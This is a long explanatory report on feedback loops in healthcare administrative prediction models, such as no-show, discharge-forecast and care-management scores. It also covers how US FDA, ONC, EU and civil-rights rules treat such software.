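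If an insurer stops paying on the day a model predicted a patient would leave, and the patient cannot afford to stay, the prediction comes true.

Suppose five patients need 12, 15, 17, 20 and 26 days in a nursing facility. A model predicts the average, 18 days, for each of them. If the insurer ignores the forecasts, they are wrong by four days on average. Suppose instead that the insurer ends payment on the forecast day and everyone still there goes home. Suppose also that the insurer retrains the model each year on the recorded stays of five similar patients.

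| Forecast | Recorded stays (days) | Average error of the forecast | Needed days that patients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 12, 15, 17, 18, 18 | 2.0 days | 10 |
| 16 days | 12, 15, 16, 16, 16 | 1.0 days | 15 |
| 15 days | 12, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0.6 days | 18 |
| 14.4 days | 12, 14.4, 14.4, 14.4, 14.4 | 0.5 days | 20.4 |
| Eventually 12 days | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 30 |

Each year the forecast becomes more accurate and the patients receive less care, until the predicted stay is the shortest that any of the five patients needed. A model that predicted the median would do less harm. It would predict 17 days every year, but the two patients who needed longer would still go home early.

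This example is deliberately extreme, and UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. But even if forecasts only influence when reviews happen, they could shorten some stays, and even a small effect would lower the average stay in a later model's training data.

Researchers could check this by running the model on similar patients in traditional Medicare without showing anyone the forecasts. If the insurer's members left on or just after the forecast day much more often than those patients did, the forecasts were probably influencing the members' stays. Researchers would also need to know whether the company had trained later versions of the model on those stays.

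### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave such loops a general mathematical form. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Its first example is a bank that thinks a borrower might default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of records that arises while that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D* stays the same whichever model the hospital uses. In performative prediction it depends on θ. Retraining then follows the rule

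θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(*Z*; θ)],

where *Z* is a record and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In words, next year's model is the one that best fits the records produced under this year's model.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty function is smooth and curved enough and if small changes to the model have only a limited effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

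A forecast can be stable whether or not patients are better off. The 12-day forecast is stable, and so is any shorter one. If the insurer stopped paying after one day and everyone left, a one-day forecast would be perfectly accurate. Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model as the one with the lowest error on the data it creates, and the one-day forecast meets that definition too.

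In the overbooking example, a less extreme rule can settle. Suppose the clinic predicts that each group's no-show rate will match last year's, and overbooks three more patients in every hundred for each extra percentage point in the predicted rate. As in the starting figures, the clinic then overbooks 40% of patients in a group with a predicted rate of 30%, and 10% in a group with a predicted rate of 20%.

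If the harm from overbooking builds up, so that each year's increase comes on top of the last, the gap between the groups grows by 15% a year. It doubles to about 20 points after five years and keeps growing until the clinic cannot overbook any more people. But patients may only react to how the clinic has treated them recently. In that case, each group has an underlying rate *b* (30% or 20%), and next year's rate is

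*b* + 0.05 × (3*p* − 50%) = (*b* − 2.5%) + 0.15*p*,

where *p* is the clinic's current prediction. The first year's result is the same as before, 32% and 20.5%. After that the rates barely move, settling at 32.4% and 20.6%.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the general version of this rule. If the outcome has a part *s* that the model does not affect and another part that is β times the prediction, retraining gives

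*p*_{t+1} = *s* + β*p*_t,

which settles at *s*/(1 − β) as long as β is between −1 and 1. Here β is 0.15. At the resting point the clinic predicts a 32.4% no-show rate for group A and observes 32.4%, so neither an accuracy check nor another round of retraining would reveal a problem. Yet overbooking causes 2.4 points of that rate.

Hardt presents the result as fairly good news because retraining preserves the underlying signal. If β is too large for retraining to settle by itself, developers can make it settle by adding a penalty that shrinks the predictions. This is reassuring when every group reacts in the same way, but the feedback might be twice as strong in group A, perhaps because more of its members lose hourly pay while they wait. Group A would then settle at 35.7%, and the gap would be about 15 points instead of 12.

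Hardt also shows how to estimate β from two rounds of retraining by dividing the second change in the predictions by the first. If group A's rate goes from 30% to 32% to 32.3%, β is 0.3/2 = 0.15 and the loop is dying out. If it goes from 30% to 32% to 34.3%, β is 1.15 and the gap will keep growing. A clinic could do this with its own records, but the estimate would be wrong if something else, such as a new bus route or a pandemic, affected the rate over those years.

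### When accuracy is misleading

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied what happens when people use an accurate model to decide who gets treatment. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients whom the model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people it helped most.

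Those patients now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups. The model becomes better at distinguishing patients who will live from those who will die. A hospital that monitored this ability would conclude the model was working well.

The researchers proved that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the model's score by more than 0.1 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used for the no-show models. Real programmes are more complicated, and the paper does not estimate how often such harm occurs. The same logic would apply to an insurer that reserved rehabilitation for the patients with the best predicted recovery.

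A model is calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, then using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. Steady calibration can therefore mean that a model is useless, though hospitals often take it as a sign that the model is still good.

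A warning system's measured accuracy can fall because the system is helping patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes software that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond to a warning and prevent the problem, the warning looks like a false alarm.

### Retraining models that are already in use

When a clinic uses a model's predictions to prevent bad outcomes, retraining can make the model worse. Suppose the clinic phones everyone whose predicted chance of missing a visit is above 30%. Some patients have a 40% chance without a call and a 25% chance with one. After a year of calls, the records show that 25% of them missed their visits. The retrained model puts them below the threshold, the calls stop and their missed-visit rate returns to 40%. At the next retraining, the calls start again. The clinic could keep alternating, even though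 the patients' underlying risk never changed. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this danger "updating away useful signals".

Most of the numbers come from simulations of clinical models. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes how researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated hospitals that used models to predict deaths and acute kidney injury. After one retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model created after the kidney model was already in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This last finding matters for hospitals that run several administrative models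 at once, because a programme that phones high-risk patients changes the records another model uses to predict emergency visits.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, found a smaller effect in CHARTwatch, a model that a Toronto hospital has used since 2020 to predict when ward patients will deteriorate. They used surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome, then simulated retraining with rates in the estimated range. Each retraining changed the model's performance by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. The damage seems to depend heavily on how effective the response to an alert is, since an alert that rarely changes the outcome will not often distort the data.

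Retraining is much safer when predictions do not affect the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts at triage which patients a hospital will admit. On six years of past records, retraining the model every six months raised its average score from 0.875 to 0.893. Nobody had used its predictions during those years, so they could not have influenced who was admitted.

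Scotland has faced the problem in a live system. Its SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year for most of the population, and family doctors can use it to find patients who need extra support. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was built from records for 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores. If doctors had helped people with a certain risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in the new data, and the new score could direct support away from those people.

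The researchers proposed showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. In the phone-call example, this would keep the patients' score at 40%, so the calls would continue. The displayed scores would be slightly less accurate, with some risks overestimated. Liley and colleagues describe the hazard clearly but did not measure how much the third version had changed the data.

### What has been observed in administrative systems

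In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that researchers had found feedback loops in predictive policing but had "not yet observed" them in health care. For administrative software, there is still better evidence for individual links in these loops than for complete loops.

| Loop | Observed in systems in use | Based on theory or simulation |
|---|---|---|
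| Overbooking | An Italian MRI centre overbooked by predicted no-shows, and patients waited slightly longer | The extra waiting makes patients miss later visits |
| Refused care | UnitedHealthcare used past denial rates to help choose which requests to review | Missing outcomes keep wrong refusals in place after retraining |
| Discharge forecasts | naviHealth staff used forecasts to help choose review dates | Forecasts shorten stays, and later forecasts learn from the shorter stays |

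The lack of complete examples is only weak evidence that these feedback loops are rare. To find one, a researcher needs the scores, the decisions and several years of later records, and usually only the hospital, the insurer or the vendor has all three.

### Ways to recover the missing information

An insurer can learn about the people it refuses by making random exceptions. Suppose it would refuse 1,000 nursing-facility requests in a year but approves 50 at random, and 20 of those 50 patients clearly benefit. The best estimate is that 40% of the refused patients would have benefited, though with only 50 exceptions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. With 200 exceptions, the range would narrow to between 33% and 47%. At the average traditional Medicare paid for a stay in 2022, the 50 approvals would cost about $730,000.

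Another method is to leave some people unscored. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose choosing this group at random, having staff treat them as they would if the score did not exist, and training the next version only on their data. Patients who were scored but got no help are not a substitute, because staff may have had reasons for not helping them.

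The held-out group has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without any benefit from the score. Under the paper's assumptions, the total benefit lost to this compromise is proportional to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the size of the population. A population eight times as large would lose four times as much in total, but half as much per person. Holdouts therefore suit a national programme better than a single clinic.

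Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that the idea looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives can be worse because they leave everyone with inaccurate scores. They illustrate the danger with a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score can settle at 30% after repeated retraining. The patient then gets milder treatment than she needs, which leaves her actual risk at 30% and makes the score look correct.

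The ethical objection to holding patients out is strongest when the software gives people something useful, such as a nurse's help, and mostly disappears when it imposes a burden. A patient held out of overbooking gets a slot to herself, and one held out of discharge forecasting loses nothing if the forecast would only have been used to end payment sooner. Where it would be unfair to treat neighbouring patients differently, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest randomizing by caregiver, so that only some caregivers have access to the model. A health system could also randomize whole clinics or teams of reviewers.

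All of these methods depend on good records. For each refused request, an insurer would need to keep the score, the threshold at the time, the reason for the refusal and what care the patient got instead. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* similarly concludes from the simulations of mortality and kidney models that hospitals need to track which patients the predictions affected. Developers can then leave those patients out of the next training set. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may help. But this could cause the opposite error, because the only patients with alerts left in the data are those who deteriorated, which makes patients with alerts look at higher risk than they are.

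Records also allow statistical corrections where randomization is not possible. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers how to tell whether a model has got worse or only appears to have because it helps prevent the outcomes it predicts. The distinction is easiest to make when staff introduce a new treatment together with the model and give it only after an alert, and hardest when other changes in care happen at the same time.

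Finally, hospitals and insurers can judge a model by outcomes that its decisions do not directly determine. An insurer that ends payment on day 12 controls the length of the stay, but not whether the patient falls at home the following week. In the nursing-facility example, the forecast's error drops to zero, but a rise in falls or returns to hospital could show that four of the five patients left too soon. Blood tests can provide the same kind of check on a score based on spending, as they did in the 2019 study of care management. Even these measures have gaps, because a patient who cannot get an appointment may not have had a blood test either.

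## Why medical device rules leave administrative software out

Hospitals and insurers that check their software in these ways mostly do so by choice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but under US law, software that double-books patients or picks them for extra care is not a medical device. The FDA therefore generally cannot demand evidence that this software is safe and effective, as it can for a heart monitor or a cancer-detection program.

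### How the maker's purpose decides

In US law, a medical device is a product that its maker intends to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition is broad enough to include software as well as pacemakers and tongue depressors. The FDA can judge the maker's intention from labels, advertising and promotional claims, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026).

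If one company sells an admission model to managers for planning beds and another sells the same model to nurses for triage, the two products can have different legal status.

The law also classifies each function of a product separately. An electronic health record might contain both a no-show score and a program that looks for tumours in scans. The FDA can regulate only the tumour program, although it may consider whether the rest of the product affects how well that program works.

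Developers usually make the first judgment about whether their software is a medical device. FDA offers them an online questionnaire, the *Digital Health Policy Navigator*. If a developer answers yes when asked whether a function is for administrative support of a health care facility, the result is "likely not a device". Bass, Berry & Sims warns that companies selling nearly identical patient-monitoring software may reach different conclusions about whether it is a device. A product can also become a device later if its maker adds a feature that predicts risk or suggests a diagnosis.

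### What Congress excluded in 2016

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lists five kinds of software function that do not count as devices. Paragraph (1)(A) covers functions intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". Its examples include appointment schedules, claims and billing information, admissions, determining eligibility for health benefits, "population health management", and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness".

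The law grew out of bills introduced in the House in 2013 and the Senate in 2015. Another law firm, Akin Gump, wrote in *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) that both bills aimed to give developers clearer rules and spare lower-risk software from unnecessary regulation. For administrative software, the new wording mostly matched the FDA's existing practice. The agency wrote in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) that it had not historically considered most of these functions to be devices.

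So the 2016 law probably freed few administrative products from active regulation. Its bigger effect was to write the boundary into statute. Before 2016, the FDA could have started regulating a borderline product if it found that the product met the general definition of a device. Now the agency would usually need Congress to change the law first.

The clause about historical claims data closely describes the care-management score with the best-documented racial bias, which used past claims to predict future spending. Congress passed the exclusion almost three years before Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings on the score, so legislators did not have that evidence.

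The administrative exclusion does not fit the product perfectly, because it applies to functions and the product had more than one. According to UnitedHealth, the product also found gaps in patients' care. Telling a doctor that a patient with diabetes has not had an eye examination is closer to recommending care, which falls under a different part of section 520(o). But the bias was in the spending prediction, which the administrative exclusion describes.

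It is less clear how the exclusion applies to insurers. Its list of functions includes deciding who is eligible for benefits, but an insurer is not obviously a "health care facility". This may not matter much in practice, because a tool that a company intends only for deciding what to pay for probably does not meet the definition of a device, even without the exclusion.

### Whether the FDA can take software back

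Congress let the FDA bring some of the excluded software back under device rules if the agency finds that using it would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences." The FDA must then publish its evidence and a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comments, and issue a final order.

This power does not extend to administrative software. The statute applies it only to the functions in subparagraphs (C), (D) and (E), which are electronic patient records, the transfer and display of test results, and certain decision support for clinicians. Administrative support is in subparagraph (A). The law firm Akin Gump reads the law the same way.

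A footnote in the FDA's 2019 guidance describes the power as applying to everything from (A) to (D), which would include administrative software. This conflicts with the statute, which prevails because the guidance does not bind even the FDA.

The FDA may have another route, because section 520(o) preserves its authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the category for the riskiest devices, which normally need approval before sale. One of those criteria is a "potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Akin Gump thinks the FDA could conceivably use this route more easily than the formal process for reclaiming software. It also suggests that the agency could ask a maker to show that lighter rules would keep its software safe, but calls this a potentially aggressive reading of the law.

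The class III route seems unlikely to bring most administrative software under FDA regulation. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the FDA would probably still have to show that the maker intended the product for a medical purpose. That might be possible for a tool that ranks sick patients, but it would be hard for one that fills a clinic's empty appointment slots or estimates who will pay a bill.

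### The FDA's 2024 review

Congress required the FDA to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits to health of the excluded software. The fourth, FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (December 2024), found more benefits than risks across the five categories.

The agency searched for research and adverse-event reports from the United States between July 2022 and July 2024. It also interviewed outside experts and took public comments for a month. It included evidence regardless of how rigorous the study was, so the review is broad, but counting the benefits and risks gives little indication of their size.

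About five pages deal with administrative software. Most of the studies they cover concern tools that nobody would expect to deny anyone care. One hospital's new pharmacy inventory system was about 6% more accurate than the old one. In another study, a note in the electronic health record helped emergency staff recognize which families needed an interpreter. Others looked at booking appointments for new mothers, modernizing call centres for military veterans, and software for scheduling trainee doctors' shifts.

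The review's pages on administrative software do not cover overbooking based on no-show scores, choosing patients for extra care by predicted cost, automated prior authorization or payment-likelihood scores. Obermeyer and colleagues' study was published before the search period. But the Senate's investigation of Medicare Advantage was under way during that period, and Samorani and colleagues had already published their estimate of longer waits for Black patients. The review's finding is therefore reasonable for the tools it covers but is not evidence about those most likely to restrict care.

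The FDA found a single adverse-event report about administrative software. A radiology system failed to send an examination to the scheduling queue when a user moved to another examination before saving some notes. Nobody reported patient harm, but the person who filed the report said the fault could have delayed care.

Adverse-event reports can reveal a delay if someone notices a fault, but they are much less likely to reveal harm from software that works as its designers intended. Suppose a care-management score wrongly excludes 200 patients from a programme, and 30 of them go into hospital over the next year instead of the 20 who would have gone with the programme's help. The ten extra hospital stays are serious harm by the FDA's definition, but nobody can tell which 10 of the 30 the programme would have prevented. Each admission looks like an ordinary case of heart failure or diabetes,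 and the doctor on the ward may not know that the patient had a score.

Refusals of coverage are also hard to detect through adverse event reports. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing facility may appeal or complain to a state regulator, but has little reason to report it to the FDA's database of device faults. Nobody is legally required to report adverse events involving non-device software, and the FDA acknowledges that its review may under-represent them for this reason. It also warns that the reports it receives cannot show how common a problem is.

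Comparing groups of patients, as the 2019 study did, would work better than waiting for reports. The law does not stop the FDA from discussing such research in its reviews, but the biennial report does not give the agency power to make vendors hand over the data.

The FDA's next review is due this month. In July 2026 the agency asked for comments by August 13. As of December 2, the page where it announces these reviews, *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026), listed no 2026 report. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the FDA wanted input on topics including user training, oversight of software's recommendations, and whether staff ignore alerts or rely on them too much. These are useful questions about the people who operate the software, but they are less likely to produce evidence about patients who never got an appointment.

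### What changed in January 2026

In January 2026, the FDA revised its policy on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. The revision did not change the administrative exclusion, because clinical decision support falls under subparagraph (E). The revision still matters here because some software used to decide who gets care is on the border between the two categories.

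Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the decision-support exemption from device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

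The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) relaxes the treatment of software that gives only one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software a device, but does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance gives the example of a program that sends each patient with chronic low back pain either to a surgical spine specialist or to treatment without surgery. A hospital could use such a program to control who joins a surgeon's waiting list.

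The policy is stricter for urgent decisions. The FDA does not think a professional has time to review the basis for a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task, so it still treats software for such tasks as a device. It gives the example of back pain caused by an injury, which may need immediate treatment. An emergency triage tool that recommends a priority level within seconds would probably be a device for the same reason, unless its maker could show that its purpose was purely administrative.

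Software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients also meets the definition of a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules under other policies it has. This could affect the AI agents that answer clinics' phones. An agent that only books appointments is administrative, but one that also tells a caller her chest pain can wait a few days is probably a device.

The guidance might also reassure vendors that want to reduce bias by predicting illness instead of cost but could worry that this would make their scores clinical. The exclusion for population health management would probably still cover a score that only selects patients for a programme. If a vendor also marketed the score to doctors for treatment decisions, the guidance suggests that the FDA would often not enforce device rules. The FDA does not intend to enforce them for some software that predicts a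 patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information, but it would for software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

The FDA has only chosen not to pursue the back-pain software, so it can withdraw its guidance if the software turns out to keep people from surgery they need. The law itself excludes administrative scheduling tools, so the FDA could not bring one under its rules by changing its guidance.

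### Transparency rules for health records

For almost two years, a different federal agency, ONC, has required some information about predictive models, whether or not they are medical devices. ONC, the health information technology office behind the hospital survey figures, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

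Since January 2025, companies supplying a predictive tool as part of a certified product have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, the data it learned from, its known risks, its performance and how the developer would maintain it. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks.

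The requirement did not depend on whether software was a medical device, so it could in principle have covered a no-show score built into a health record. But the information went to the software's users, not to the patients it scored, and the requirement did not cover an insurer's own review software unless it came with a certified product.

ONC has now decided to remove the model card requirement, even though its final rule is milder than the one it proposed. The proposal, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule eliminated 14, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026).

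ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on October 28, 2026. It generally takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, though some parts start on January 1, 2027. Hospitals will therefore soon have no federal certification rule entitling them to this information, although they can still ask for it in a contract.

ONC argues that lighter rules will give developers more time to meet providers' needs and that easier certification will increase competition. The whole rule is projected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs, and the model cards account for only part of that (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first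 interoperability*.

There is little evidence the cards helped patients, but they had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC proposed removing them. A fair test would have checked whether hospitals read the cards and then rejected or changed any models.

The earlier cases suggest that disclosure helps only when someone acts on it. The San Francisco team rebuilt Epic's no-show model after examining its inputs, but hospitals bought the care-management score even though it was known to predict cost. A card stating this would have helped only if a buyer had asked whether spending was a good measure of need.

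### Europe and the United Kingdom

European device law also depends on whether the maker intends a medical purpose, so it leaves out much of the same software. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second test based on a list of "high-risk" uses, which can cover an administrative tool even if it isn't a medical device.

The list includes AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw those services. It also includes AI used for emergency patient triage and for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

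These duties have not started yet. The Act was originally going to apply them from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses described here.

The table compares how the two systems would probably treat software like the examples in earlier sections.

| Software | Medical device in the US? | High-risk use in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Score that predicts spending from past claims, used to choose patients for extra care | No, excluded by statute | Probably, if a public body uses it to decide who is eligible |
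| No-show model used for double-booking | No, excluded by statute | Not on the list |
| Emergency triage tool | Probably | Yes |
| Learned model that sets home-care hours in a public programme | Probably not | Yes |
| Fixed formula that sets home-care hours, as in Arkansas | Probably not | Probably not, because it may not count as AI |

The last row shows a weakness in the European approach. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only apply rules written entirely by people, such as the Arkansas formula, which is among the best-documented cases of software that cut people's care. The Act also has gaps in how it treats insurers. Its list includes pricing private health policies, but it includes deciding whether to pay a private patient's claim only if the insurer is acting for a public authority.

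The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, advises that software is unlikely to be a device if its function is only administrative, such as booking an appointment. In practice, British device rules leave out much the same software as American ones.

England's National Health Service has safety standards for health IT that can apply to software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organizations that use their products. Both require a log of hazards, a written safety case and a named clinician responsible for safety. A lost referral fits naturally into a hazard log, but a team might not think to record that one group of patients waits longer than another, since the standards focus on clinical safety and not on fairness.

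### Should device regulators cover it?

The argument for leaving this software out is stronger than the cases of harm might suggest. A faulty insulin pump can kill someone directly, while a scheduling program cannot. The FDA has a limited number of reviewers, and reviewing billing software would leave them less time for pumps. Review also costs companies money, which they would probably pass on to hospitals, and small vendors would find it hardest to afford.

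Device review might also miss the problem. The FDA asks whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use. A score whose stated purpose was to predict cost might pass, even if hospitals then used it to decide who needed help.

Many important choices are also made locally, such as where to set a threshold and whether to double-book high-risk patients or phone them. A regulator reviewing the software before sale would not see these choices. Such review could also delay fixes if a vendor had to submit a new application each time it retrained a model or corrected its target.

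Administrative software can still harm patients even when it poses no physical hazard. If a triage tool ranks an urgent patient too low, that patient can wait hours longer in a busy department, and patients can deteriorate when they lose rehabilitation or help at home. It makes little sense to exempt a product entirely because the harm it causes comes from delayed treatment rather than bad treatment.

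The objections to full device review also apply less strongly to lighter rules. Without approving every scheduling program before sale, a regulator could require vendors to disclose what their software predicts and report how sick patients with the same score are in each group. It could also require large vendors to investigate complaints about delayed or refused care. The FDA may not be the best agency for this, since civil rights and insurance regulators already have some responsibility for how hospitals and insurers treat people.

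Congress could also add administrative software to the list of functions that the FDA can bring back under device regulation. This small change would leave ordinary billing and scheduling tools exempt unless the agency found a serious danger. It would not achieve much by itself, though, because the FDA would need evidence of serious harm, and neither vendors nor hospitals have to report it.

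## What discrimination law and insurance law require

Unlike device law, discrimination law applies to the organizations that use software, so a hospital can violate it by using a scheduling program that the FDA has no authority over. Insurance law sets rules for how insurers may refuse to pay for care.

### The 2024 rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Most hospitals and health insurers receive some. If an insurer gets federal money for one kind of plan, the ban applies to all its plans.

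In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tools, automated or not, that an organization uses "to support clinical decision-making". Hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. The ban took effect in July 2024, and organizations had until May 2025 to comply with the other two duties.

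In the rule's preamble, available from GovInfo, HHS gives the example of an older equation for estimating kidney function. The equation adjusted results for Black patients, so they had to have more advanced kidney failure than other patients to qualify for the same care. A hospital could comply by switching to a newer equation that leaves race out.

The rule also covers paper flowcharts and fixed formulas, so a home-care formula like the one in Arkansas could fall under it. State Medicaid programmes must also comply.

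HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule case by case. It considers an organization's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer told them about possible discrimination, and whether the organization has a process for evaluating its tools. If an organization refuses to cooperate or change, the office can start proceedings to cut off its federal funding.

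During the pandemic, the office's investigations led six states to revise their guidelines on who should get scarce hospital treatment. Those were written guidelines that officials could read and amend, so they were easier to investigate than a vendor's score.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026, HHS confirmed in the Federal Register that the other provisions, including the section on decision tools, remain in force.

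### Which administrative tools the rule covers

The preamble says that the section on decision tools applies to tools for prior authorization and for judging whether care is medically necessary, and to tools that allocate resources if they affect the care of particular patients. It says the section does not apply to scheduling, billing, automated coding or staffing when these are "unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care". Whether the rule covers a program can therefore depend on how a hospital uses it.

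The rule probably doesn't cover a no-show model that a clinic uses only to double-book. In the same document, HHS mentioned research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients, and asked the public whether to extend the rule to these tools. The regulations in force in July 2026 still did not include this extension. But the rule would probably apply if a doctor used a patient's high no-show score to decide against a treatment that needs several visits, because the model would then be supporting a clinical decision.

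The rule probably covers a care-programme score, because the score influences which patients get a nurse's help. Some commenters on the draft rule named scores based on past spending as an example of harmful tools, and HHS repeated the example in its preamble.

However, the duty to identify tools covers only those whose inputs directly measure a protected characteristic. HHS decided not to make hospitals search for indirect measures because there are so many. The vendor of the score in the 2019 study had left race out. A hospital using it today would still have to identify it, because age and sex were among the inputs, but might decide that using both was medically reasonable and not investigate further. If a vendor removed age and sex too, neither duty would apply, even if the score ranked patients by spending.

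The general ban would still apply to that score, and HHS warned hospitals to be careful with tools known to use indirect measures. A hospital could hardly claim that the problem with using spending as such a measure was unknown. But the duties meant to make hospitals look for bias do not fit its best-documented case very well.

The rule does not cover a payment-likelihood score that a billing office uses to choose who gets a reminder. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a hospital uses the score to decide who must pay a deposit before an operation. The deposit can delay care, but the billing office made the decision for financial reasons, so the rule's wording probably favours the hospital.

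Section 1557's general ban on discrimination covers all of a hospital's operations, including appointment booking, so it applies even to software that falls outside the section on decision tools. Epic's no-show model used ethnicity as an input when the San Francisco team examined it. A clinic that used a score with that input to double-book patients could face a claim that it had treated people differently because of their ethnicity.

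### What hospitals and patients have to be told

Many commenters on the draft rule asked HHS to make hospitals tell patients about the tools they use, since patients cannot otherwise know that a hospital has broken the rule. HHS refused because hospitals change their tools often and notices cost money, but it called disclosure a best practice. Without a required notice, a patient kept out of a care programme because of a score is unlikely to complain.

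Hospitals, by contrast, said they could not audit every algorithm they bought and should not be liable for bias they did not know about. HHS responded by requiring only "reasonable efforts". A hospital does not have to obtain a vendor's training data, but if it has reason to think that a tool could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the vendor. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) that organizations must set up policies and procedures for assessing these tools, but HHS itself treats written policies as one option.

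HHS expected hospitals to get much of their information from ONC's model cards, which ONC is about to stop requiring. This could weaken the civil rights rule even if its text stays the same. When enforcing the rule, one factor HHS considers is what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination, so a hospital that hears less from the developer will find it easier to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

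### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Section 1557 borrows from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. For about 60 years, federal regulations under Title VI banned both intentional discrimination and neutral rules with discriminatory effects.

On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. It did not ask for public comments first, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). LeadingAge lists three of the provisions that HHS removed:

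- a ban on criteria or methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin
- a requirement that organizations that discriminated in the past act to overcome the effects
- permission to give race special consideration so that a programme reaches groups it has not served adequately

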